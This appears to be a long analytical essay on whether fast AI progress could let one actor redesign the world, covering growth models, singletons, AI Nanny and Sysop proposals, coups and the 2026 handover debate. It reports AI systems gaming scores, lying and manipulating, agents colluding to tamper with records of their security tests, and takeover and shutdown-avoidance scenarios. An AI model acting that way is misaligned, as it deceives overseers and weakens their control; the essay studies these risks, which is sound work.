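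The historical evidence behind the model is weaker than the model's precise figures suggest. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

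The model also assumes that AI will spread through the economy no faster than computers improved. In a reply, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, expecting automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti consider. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI executives to such bottlenecks. But the estimate of σ matters less if AI soon removes the bottlenecks, and economists can't learn how soon that will happen from past automation, such as threshing machines and spreadsheets.

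Weak links may also make AI more dangerous. In the working-paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that an economy needs nearly every link to improve before it grows much faster, whereas an attacker has to break only one. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. Slow economic growth would therefore be poor evidence that AI was safe.

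### How quickly organizations change

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known case for slow change. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool whose effects depend on how people adopt it, not as a separate species that acts on the world independently. Normal technologies can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet among them.

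Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. They criticize both AI leaders who assume that superintelligence will remove such obstacles and people who treat the obstacles as permanent. Regulators could change the rules for trials, and computer simulations might replace some testing.

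This argument is strong for the next few years, when people will still decide whether to adopt each new system. It is weaker for the kind of economy Binder describes, in which new companies could run automated factories without persuading an existing workforce to change. Binder compares the spread of AI workers to the arrival of skilled immigrants, who can fit into existing jobs. But even very capable immigrants or AI workers would need permission to treat patients or put up a power line.

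Current adoption data give some support to both views. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* reports that the share of people using generative AI at work is still rising toward 50% in two surveys but falling in a third. US firms lead in adoption but expect to increase their use only slightly. Such surveys count both people who use a chatbot once a week and companies that have rebuilt themselves around AI, so they can't show how far the reorganization has gone.

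Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, thinks AI could transform the world even without an intelligence explosion. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that no mathematician had solved, which nobody counts as an explosion. If progress continues at this rate, he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years. He also thinks robotics is within reach of current methods.

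Smith also doubts that smooth progress in AI would produce smooth economic growth. Companies usually adopt a technology when it becomes useful enough to be worth the cost, and productivity in that line of work then rises very quickly for a short time. He cites studies that found this pattern with electrification and computer-controlled machines, and calls the results "little local Singularities". US factories as a whole took decades to benefit from electricity, which is consistent with this pattern because individual factories could change quickly but at different times.

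Whether growth looks explosive across the whole economy would then depend on how many of these changes happen together. Suppose every industry doubles its output once, when AI becomes good enough for it. If the industries double one after another over 30 years, the economy grows by an extra 2.3% a year. If they all double within the same three years, it grows by an extra 26% a year and then returns to its old pace. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly argue that rapid automation could cause a large but temporary surge. Changes would be more likely to cluster with one general AI system that improved at many kinds of work at once than they were with electric motors.

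### What the economic data show

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, suggested six tests that use ordinary statistics to check whether an economic singularity is approaching. He defined this as a point after which growth accelerates sharply because improvements in computing and AI keep building on one another. The tests included whether productivity was growing faster and whether a rising share of income was going to the owners of capital, such as machines and software. He concluded that the singularity was not near, which *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarizes as not before 2100.

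Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates the exercise, keeping three of Nordhaus's tests and adding others for a total of 12 indicators. On July 1, six indicators, including output and productivity growth, gave neutral evidence. Four, including interest rates and electricity generation, gave mild evidence of a transformation. The other two, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, gave strong evidence. Overall, the researchers saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

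The label "strong" is slightly misleading because the researchers compare recent figures with the level the trend had reached in 2010. An indicator can therefore score highly just by continuing to rise as it did before. They say both strong indicators are continuing old upward trends.

Newer US figures look somewhat better. Brown (2026) reports the latest estimate of output growth in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, and Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) gives the long-run average. The productivity and labor figures below come from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The investment figures are first estimates from Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

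| Measure, third quarter of 2026 | Latest figure | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth, annual rate | 4.3% | 3.1% on average since 1947 |
| Growth in output per hour over the past year | 2.1% | 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 |
| Growth in investment in information processing equipment, annual rate | 37.4% | 12.7% for all business investment |
| Workers' share of output | 53.0% | The lowest since records began in 1947 |

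The 4.3% is a single quarter's growth, expressed as an annual rate. Output grew at a rate of 2.2% in the second quarter and 0.2% at the end of 2025. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, cites an estimate of 2.9% for the current quarter. The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%, and Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) explains that new figures for software prices led the upward revision to investment. Those figures could change again in December.

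Productivity is a better guide. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% before. If it kept growing at the new rate for a decade, workers would produce about 7% more per hour than they would have at the old one. That would be welcome, but far from explosive growth. AI can't account for all of the improvement, because the period began three years before ChatGPT was released.

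The clearest effect of AI so far is on investment. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are spending more, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined. Much of the equipment is imported, so the spending adds less to US output than its size suggests, according to Econbrowser. Building a data center adds to output whether or not the AI inside later makes anyone more productive.

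These figures fit Jones and Tonetti's slower setting better than their faster one, in which income per person already grows at 4.2% a year in 2020. They are a much weaker test of Binder's forecast and Erdil and Besiroglu's, because in both, growth takes off only once AI can replace most workers. The early signs of an industrial explosion would be a rush to build robots and automated factories, and rising machinery prices. US manufacturing shows little of this so far, and its output per hour grew at an annual rate of just 0.3% in the third quarter.

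The Stanford researchers track an estimate of the share of electronics spending that ultimately goes to owners of capital instead of workers, across the whole supply chain. This indicator would be especially informative because the share would approach 100% if robots and chips could build more robots and chips without human help. In July it was flat or falling slightly.

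## What it would mean for an AI to design the world

An economy in which robots build more robots could cover the planet with factories without anyone having planned the result. World design is different because it is deliberate. It has five conditions:

1. **A goal for the world.** The agent wants the world as a whole to be arranged in a particular way. Wanting to win a market or prove a theorem does not count.
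2. **A good enough model.** The agent can predict the effects of its actions well enough to tell whether they bring the goal closer.
3. **Control of the means.** It can get factories, power stations, police and courts to carry out the plan, even when some people object.
4. **Unity of decision.** One person, institution or AI has the final say, or several act on a single plan.
5. **Lasting effect.** The arrangement survives long enough that opponents can't simply undo it.

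Rapid progress in AI would meet at most the second condition and part of the third. A company's AI might come to understand economies, the climate and human behavior far better. It might also design better robots or write more persuasive arguments, which would help it gain control of the means. But the company wouldn't own most of the world's factories or have the authority to pass laws, and it might have equally capable rivals.

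Rapid AI progress wouldn't give an AI a goal for the world. A translation system could surpass every human translator without any preference about how society should work. Rapid progress also wouldn't make an arrangement of society last, since a better AI system might overturn it a year later.

Some AI theorists would reply that the missing goal matters little, because almost any ambitious goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources and stop people from interfering. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler agrees that a wide range of goals would have this effect, but says that some would not, and that not every intelligent system pursues goals in the relevant sense. An AI that gathers resources might transform the world, but it could do so without having a goal for how the rest of the world is arranged.

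The label "planetary architect", for an AI that meets all five conditions, does not seem to be an established term. It does not mean the same thing as "planetary sapience". Noema's *Planetary Sapience* argues that worldwide computing, which now mostly predicts what individuals will do next, should help people understand and create a shared future. The idea behind "planetary architect" comes from several writers with quite different aims.

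### One operating system for the solar system

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described a "Sysop Scenario", named after the system operator of a computer network. A friendly superintelligence would become the operating system of the solar system, and later of all human space. People could do what they liked with the matter they owned, but an attempt to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbor's house would fail, like an illegal operation on a computer. Everyone alive could choose between staying on Earth and moving their mind onto a computer, with a six-billionth share of the solar system.

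Yudkowsky was arguing against a future like the one in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, with many independent communities. If each community had its own superintelligent AI and impenetrable defenses, nobody could stop one whose rulers tortured its inhabitants. And sooner or later somebody would create an aggressive AI, which would conquer everyone who lacked such defenses. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new AI had an independent 1% chance of being an aggressor, there would be a 37% chance of creating 100 AIs without an aggressor, and a less than 1% chance of creating 500 without one.

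The card argument also counts against the Sysop, because a world with one ruling AI makes everyone's future depend on a single card. The argument also assumes that peaceful AIs couldn't cooperate to contain an aggressor, as countries sometimes do. Yudkowsky recognized that the danger of relying on a single system could be a reason to prefer many independent civilizations. He thought a friendly AI would have to settle the question itself, using facts its programmers might not know. The Sysop was therefore his guess about what such an AI would choose, not something he wanted programmers to build in.

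If an AI designs the world, its goal is extremely important. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a goal that would not depend on the programmers' own morality. Programmers who wrote down their favorite principles would impose them on everyone and would probably get some of them wrong. Many people once considered slavery normal, and future generations may be as horrified by something people do today as we are by slavery.

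Yudkowsky proposed instead that the AI work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so granting his request would not give him what he wants. On harder questions, the AI would predict how the views of Fred and everyone else would develop if they learned more and had years to reflect, and it would act where the predictions agreed. Yudkowsky suggested that it should need less agreement to prevent something than to make something happen, and should leave options open where the predictions diverged.

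Yudkowsky didn't expect such an AI to manage people's daily lives. It might set a few background rules that worked like laws of nature and were simple enough for everyone to learn. Aging is a background rule of the present world that he would change. The AI could also replace itself with anything people's extrapolated wishes favored, including a constitution or no AI at all. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagined a superintelligence that set up better rules, faded into the background and vanished when people no longer needed it.

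People's extrapolated wishes might still conflict, or agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky admitted that if 80% of humanity remained selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. Guaranteed rights could prevent this, but the programmers would then be deciding for humanity after all. He expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

He considered appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. This would protect against an obvious disaster but much less against subtle mistakes, because even a good future would shock the judge in some ways, as the United States of 2000 would have shocked many Americans in 1800. A more basic weakness is that the proposal describes what the AI should aim for but not how to build one that does.

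### A permanent authority or a temporary one

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. The definition concerns unity and control more than any particular plan. The agency could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could even be a moral code, if enough people enforced it on one another and it led them to act together. People living in a singleton could still pursue very different aims, as they do in a liberal democracy.

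Bostrom is interested in singletons because they could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. Two countries may both want to end an arms race, for example, but neither can safely stop first. A singleton could make both stop. It could also prevent a wasteful race to colonize space, or stop one group from using a technological lead to take most of the world's resources.

Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, partly because people have moved from small bands to city-states, nation states and international organizations. But the trend is less clear than that, since the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193, largely because empires broke up. A bad singleton would be unusually hard to escape. People can leave a badly governed country, and its rivals may overtake it or provide a better example. A singleton has no rivals, and Bostrom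 warns that surveillance and mind control could make it permanent.

A singleton could exist without designing the world. A world government that only prevented wars, for example, would have unity and control but hardly a plan for the world's institutions. Designing the world does require something close to a singleton, at least for the systems the agent wants to arrange.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a temporary AI guardian. He argued that people can't halt technology, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, and that human institutions are increasingly unable to monitor it. He also thought a guardian of limited intelligence would be much easier to build than an AI that stayed friendly while redesigning itself.

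In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel presented an "AI Nanny" as one way that one of Chalmers's motivational defeaters might come about, with people deliberately building an AI to delay the singularity or prevent it forever. The AI Nanny would use worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots to suppress dangerous technologies, and it would help to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Its goals would include a strong inhibition against changing those goals or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose. Within 200 years, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

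Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel's plan does avoid one hard problem, since the Nanny wouldn't have to keep its goals intact while radically changing itself. But its builders would still have to specify those goals, which he concedes is a tough problem without a perfect solution. Two of the goals could easily conflict, because the Nanny must stop any technology that threatens its ability to do its job but also allow someone to build the more intelligent AI that will replace it.

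Goertzel suggests that the Nanny's intelligence might be as far above people's as people's is above apes', which would make its work very difficult for people to check. He says installing it would require either one party to act without everyone else's permission or the most powerful governments to cooperate more closely than they do now.

### Lovelock's cyborgs

The most literal picture of a redesigned planet comes from James Lovelock, the British scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis. The hypothesis treats the Earth as a self-regulating system that life helps to keep habitable. In his 2019 book *Novacene*, Lovelock predicted an age of "cyborgs", meaning electronic beings that design and build themselves, starting from today's AI systems. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, his 2020 adaptation of the book for Nautilus, he wrote that they would soon be thousands and then millions of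 times more intelligent than people. He did not expect war between cyborgs and people, because at first both would need living things to keep the Earth cool.

*Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (Powell, 2019) describes what James Lovelock thought might follow. The cyborgs might begin by covering large areas of the Earth with mirrors to reflect sunlight. Later they might replace plants with electronic equivalents, such as trees that bear batteries instead of fruit. Oxygen levels would then plummet, the sky would turn brown and organic life would probably die out. Lovelock was predicting this, not recommending it, though he was cheerful about it. He saw people as one stage in a process through which the universe comes to understand itself.

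It isn't clear that anyone would be in charge of these changes. Lovelock describes the cyborgs as a new kingdom of life that arises through Darwinian evolution and fills every niche on the planet. They might agree on a plan for the atmosphere, or they might change it as a by-product of how they live. Bacteria filled the air with oxygen more than two billion years ago without planning to, and the effect has lasted.

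The astrobiologist David Grinspoon told Powell that such specific predictions depend on untested assumptions about brains and consciousness. Lovelock's argument for peace also has a weakness. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock's latest book Novacene* points to passages where he considers whether the cyborgs might question staying on Earth, or whether electronic light collectors could replace photosynthesis. Either change could end the shared interest that is supposed to protect people.

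### Five cases

The five conditions separate deliberate design from other ways in which AI might transform the world:

| Case | Possible designer | What is missing | World design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI arranges the world on purpose | The AI | Nothing | Yes |
| An AI with a narrow goal remakes the planet as a side effect | The AI | A goal for the world as a whole | Usually not |
| A government plans with AI | The government | Control beyond its borders | Only if it governs the world |
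| An AI adviser proposes plans that people accept or reject | The AI | Control of the means | Not while people can refuse |
| Competing AI firms transform the planet | The firms together | A shared goal and unity of decision | No |

A working Sysop or AI Nanny would belong in the first row. Critics of central planning would doubt that any agent could have a good enough model, because people react to plans in ways that planners don't foresee. This is a good objection to an AI that tries to arrange everything in detail, but an AI that enforced a few background rules, such as a ban on certain weapons, would have to predict far less.

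In one version of the second case, imagined by Yudkowsky, an AI learns to make people smile and then fills the solar system with tiny smiling faces, because these satisfy the goal it actually learned. One could call this design, since the finished arrangement is the goal. A clearer example of a side effect would be an AI that, to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, keeps building data centers until their waste heat ruins the world's farms. It planned the data centers but had no preference about farms or the climate.

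People would be no better off if an AI killed them by accident rather than on purpose, so the difference matters mainly to anyone trying to spot the danger in advance. An inspector who searched the second AI for plans to reorganize society might find only those it needed to keep people from switching it off.

When a government plans with AI, the designers are the officials who choose the goals and can reject the plan. Suppose a country with a fifth of the world's output uses AI to plan its cities, farms and power grid. This is national planning with better tools, because the other four-fifths is outside the country's control. A world government that did the same would be designing the world, but the designers would still be people. That would be less certain if officials relied on AI so heavily that they could no longer judge its plans.

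*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes tools for much better coordination and government among the possible benefits of advanced AI. An AI adviser could provide many of these without controlling anything. But if an AI runs the hospitals and power grid so intricately that rejecting its next plan would shut them down, people have lost control over how these services are run, even if they still have a legal right to refuse.

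An adviser could also gain control through persuasion. Drexler argues that an AI working to achieve results has a reason to manipulate its clients' decisions, whereas one that predicts the results of each option need not. Suppose a city wants less traffic. If developers reward the adviser when traffic falls, it benefits from talking the city into the plan it favors. It would gain nothing by pushing a plan if they rewarded accurate forecasts for whichever plan the city chose. Drexler adds that competition may still favor AI systems whose messages appeal to people for the wrong reasons.

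### Great change without a designer

Drexler also provides the best-known picture of a world in which AI becomes vastly capable without any single agent in charge, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services. An AI service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part, with limited time and resources. AI can also develop new services, so the whole collection could improve itself recursively and reach superintelligent ability in practically every field. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity." People could buy or combine AI services for their own purposes, without any AI needing long-term goals of its own.

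Fifty rival companies using such services might cover deserts with solar panels and move most farming indoors within a few decades. Each company would plan its own part, but the overall result would depend on prices, laws and how the companies responded to one another. Someone who disliked the result would have no central planner to appeal to.

Many people may want agents anyway. An investor who wants to make money without supervising anything would pay for an AI that pursues profit by any legal means. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, notes that Drexler says little about when people would want agents. Companies now run them by the thousand, which counts against his view that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling value. Still, the agents OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem worked for a few days on a question people had set, which is close to what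 he means by a bounded task. Drexler also accepts that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to build, so the world he describes could be a stage on the way to one with a powerful agent.

Even if no such agent appears, people could lose control of the world. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, would have less reason to care what its citizens think, as is already true of some oil-rich governments.

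These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that earn more from AI could use the money to influence laws, and the new laws could make it easier to replace people. Each step might seem sensible to those who took it, since a company or country that refused would fall behind its competitors. People could permanently lose their influence over the future without a sudden jump in AI ability or an AI that wants power. This loss would meet the condition of lasting effect even though nobody designed it.

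Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if they still owned the companies, could vote, and had AI systems that served them faithfully. Those systems could warn people about what was happening and help them agree on taxes or regulations, but good advice to each person wouldn't remove the competition between them. Everyone may understand that replacing workers weakens the public's influence, while each company still loses money by being the first to stop.

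This answer is convincing where nobody can enforce an agreement, such as between rival countries. It is less convincing within a democracy, which can set the same rules for all its companies if voters act while the government still depends on them. The slow pace would give voters time to act, but would also make each step easier to ignore.

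## Whether fast progress would give one actor that power

An intelligence explosion is the usual explanation of how a single company, government or AI could become powerful enough to design the world. The argument has four premises:

1. One project pulls far ahead of the others.
2. Its lead becomes a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all opposition.
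3. The holder, human or AI, wants to rearrange the world.
4. The arrangement lasts.

Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion only a 24% chance.

### How far one project could pull ahead

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its closest rival. If AI is improving at its old pace, that lead amounts to half a year of progress. It amounts to five years of progress at the old pace if the company has spent those six months moving ten times faster. The rival may reach the same point six months later, but the leader will have advanced further by then.

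Chan and colleagues estimate that the pace of progress could take about a year and a half to increase tenfold after AI takes over all the research. If the pace follows the accelerating curve their equation describes, a rival that stays exactly six months behind would trail by about 0.6 years' worth of progress after the first six months, 0.9 years' worth after a year and 2.3 years' worth after a year and a half.

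The gaps between released models are currently small. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and trailed it by three points on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Soon afterward, he quoted users who rated Google's Gemini Neon as equal to or better than its rivals at some kinds of work. These were personal impressions, and Google employees had helped spread many of them.

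Open models, which anyone can download and run, were four months behind the best closed ones in May, according to an analysis that Chan and colleagues cite. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models, so this figure is also a rough guide to how far China is behind the US. But Chinese companies may have better unreleased models, and a model that does well on tests may do worse at real work.

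At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a four-month gap is slightly more than one doubling of the time horizon. If the leader is improving twice as fast as it used to, which is roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic, it makes as much progress in those four months as it used to make in eight. If it were improving ten times as fast, four months of progress would equal more than three years at the old pace.

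Rivals can catch up by hiring the leader's staff, reading its papers or training their own models on the answers its models give, much as Hanson expected innovations to spread. Falling costs also help. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Amodei said in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* that costs were falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $60 million two years later, which many companies and governments could afford.

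A leader could block some of these routes by keeping its best systems private, since rivals can't train on the answers of a model they can't use. Much of its lead would then not show up in public comparisons. According to Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, employees at the top AI companies already consider some models too powerful ever to release.

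Theft is harder to prevent, and because copying a model takes far less time than training one, a successful thief could erase most of a five-year lead almost at once. But a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only a tenth as many AI researchers and would start to fall behind again.

The leader might also slow down on purpose. According to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A rival willing to take more risks could use such a pause to catch up or get further ahead.

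One project could pull far ahead if it sped up well before the others, protected its models and kept up the faster pace. But released models are now close in capability, so it seems more likely that several companies would speed up within months of one another. Even then, a lead of a few months could equal years of progress at the old pace.

### From a lead to a decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with how far apart the projects are in time. If the leader were four months ahead, it would finish a three-month takeoff before its rival started. In a two-year takeoff, the rival would start when the leader was a sixth of the way through, so their takeoffs would overlap.

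Finishing first does not guarantee that a project can overcome everyone else. From 1945 to 1949, the US was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building them. Bostrom discusses this example and suggests that human leaders may not use such an advantage because they fear the risks and need many other people to cooperate. Those reasons might not apply to an AI.

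Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power depend on a rough balance of ability, and would stop working if one company, country or branch of government could "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". They think a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. People with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade key decision-makers. In the longer run, a government that had automated its main functions would need the cooperation of fewer people to seize or hold power.

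They also give reasons why this might not happen. Other countries may get the same technology soon enough to preserve the balance of power, and AI could make the world more stable in areas where defense is easier than attack. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines could also retaliate against a far more capable opponent, unless that opponent found a way to locate or disable the submarines.

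The leader would also need physical production. Binder calculates that an economy run by robots could double its output about once a year. If a country with a fifth of the world's output grew at that rate while output elsewhere stayed flat, it would match the rest of the world combined after two years. A company with 1% of world output would need between six and seven years. Binder expects a slow start, which would lengthen both times.

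Other countries would respond during those years, perhaps by copying the robots or refusing to sell the leader the minerals and machine tools it needed. If the leader sold AI services to pay for its expansion, it would make its customers stronger too. Chan and colleagues warn that rivals who feared a decisive lead might also threaten or take preemptive action. This could prevent anyone from gaining such a lead, but it would risk war.

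However, an actor might not need to outproduce its rivals, because hacking and persuasion don't require new factories. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, considers both among four kinds of advantage that AI systems might have over humanity: hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons.

A recent case shows how much power hacking could give one actor. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes it in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that gives his own views. In October, leading AI systems found critical security flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure, and the discoverers disclosed them so that people could fix them. Anyone who had kept the flaws secret would have had a powerful weapon, at least until another company's AI found them, which might not have taken long because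 companies' models are only months apart.

AI company leaders disagree about whether it is safer to spread powerful AI or to contain it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Spreading it makes it harder for one actor to gain a decisive advantage but gives more people the chance to misuse it. OpenAI wants many companies to succeed. Amodei told CBS in September that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could, according to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. He suggested some form of joint oversight by democratic governments.

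### What the holder would want

A decisive advantage would lead to world design only if its holder tried to carry out a plan for the world. The holder could be an AI with its own goals or a small group of people who controlled an AI.

Evidence is growing that AI systems sometimes act against people's wishes. Christiano argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. When developers penalize the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

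Chan and colleagues add details of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 agents to complete the security tests separately, but the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their work.

Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main difference was that the agents did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. The third premise depends on that kind of ambition. The incident is therefore much better evidence that AI systems can get around human controls than that they want to run the world. An AI might still take over to protect its scores, but it wouldn't need any view about how society should work.

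Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover is about even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes people will do better than that, but thinks the risk is very high even with realistic government responses.

For people, the motive is much easier to establish, since there have been many coups, and some dictators have tried to reorganize whole societies. But even dictators have needed soldiers and officials, who may refuse to obey. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways in which advanced AI could weaken this protection:

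- Political and military leaders could replace people with AI systems that were loyal only to them.
- The head of an AI project could build systems, such as military robots, with secret loyalties that were hard to detect.
- A few people could get exclusive access to AI that surpassed the best experts at designing weapons, planning strategy or attacking computer systems.

Forethought thinks leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt such a coup, and that one could succeed even in an established democracy. None of them has the means yet, because today's AI can't replace an army or a civil service.

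Making AI obedient would not remove this danger, since an obedient AI would also obey someone staging a coup. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require AI systems to follow the law and could publish key information about the systems they use. Citizens would also need AI tools to detect and contest abuses.

If people used AI to seize power, their coup could turn into an AI takeover, because once they had replaced everyone who might refuse an order, they would have few people left to check on the AI. Even if they kept control of their own country, they would still have to overcome or win over every other nuclear power before they could design the world.

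### Whether the arrangement would last

Rulers have lost power when they died, when their armies changed sides or when their rivals grew stronger. An AI wouldn't die of old age, and an automated army would have no soldiers to change sides. Chan and colleagues also warn that AI systems with the wrong goals could "poison" the development of their successors. Those goals might then survive after better systems replaced the ones that first had them.

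Building successors could also change the goals. Mowshowitz thinks that if AI systems did all the research, the systems they built would probably become more misaligned with each cycle. An AI that can't reliably pass on people's goals may also fail to pass on its own. A ruler could avoid this by stopping AI progress, but would have to stop it everywhere, or a rival might eventually build something stronger. The fourth premise is therefore much easier to defend if the ruler has already overcome all its rivals than if it controls only part of the world.

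People could permanently lose control even if no lasting plan replaced theirs. Mowshowitz uses "Point of No Return" for the time when human decisions can no longer change what happens, and expects people to lose the ability to change course gradually. After METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland was "very worried" that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee known as roon replied that such phrases are confusing, because some people use them to mean human extinction and others something like gradual disempowerment.

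### Handing over power without a takeoff

People could also give power away, with no takeoff or coup. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, invest money and manufacture goods better than people can, even people who use AI. If human managers only slow the company down, they have a strong reason to step aside. Competition could then spread this arrangement through the whole economy. This could happen over decades and with many equally capable companies, like the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

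Ball thinks most of the AI industry silently expects something like this. In an October lecture, covered in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry agree that it is inevitable, but not that it is good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) gives the example of someone building AI at a large laboratory, who said that rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no other option once superintelligence existed. He still thought it much better than everyone dying.

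The issue became a public dispute in November 2026. Mills, citing people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, reported that some employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once AI is clearly better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide would be irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, saying that people should drive far less if the cars are safer than human drivers.

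An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Rival executives attacked the idea without naming Anthropic. Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said that asking people to give up all control over the future in exchange for a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*.

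Amodei wrote on November 25, in response, that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security." Castro (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei's position resembles Altman's. Both men have called handing over control of society "a terrible idea". Axios told Castro that it stood by Mills's report.

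Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He said they repeated slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

He mainly replied that the original report had confused governing society with completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He opposes letting AI govern but often favors letting it complete tasks by itself, except where many people would lose their jobs too quickly or would prefer to do the work themselves. He also said that Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

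Most of Amodei's earlier remarks fit this distinction. In February he told *The New York Times* that people would want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI, which could mean driving or surgery. A passage Mills cites from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* fits less well. It describes a possible economy in which superintelligent systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, and deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But Amodei presented this as only one possibility, and he has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

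Mills also cites an old Anthropic slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that describes the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box." Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it received full corporate approval. He finds Amodei's denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and says other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. The public evidence shows that some people at Anthropic have thought this way, but not that a handover is the company's plan.

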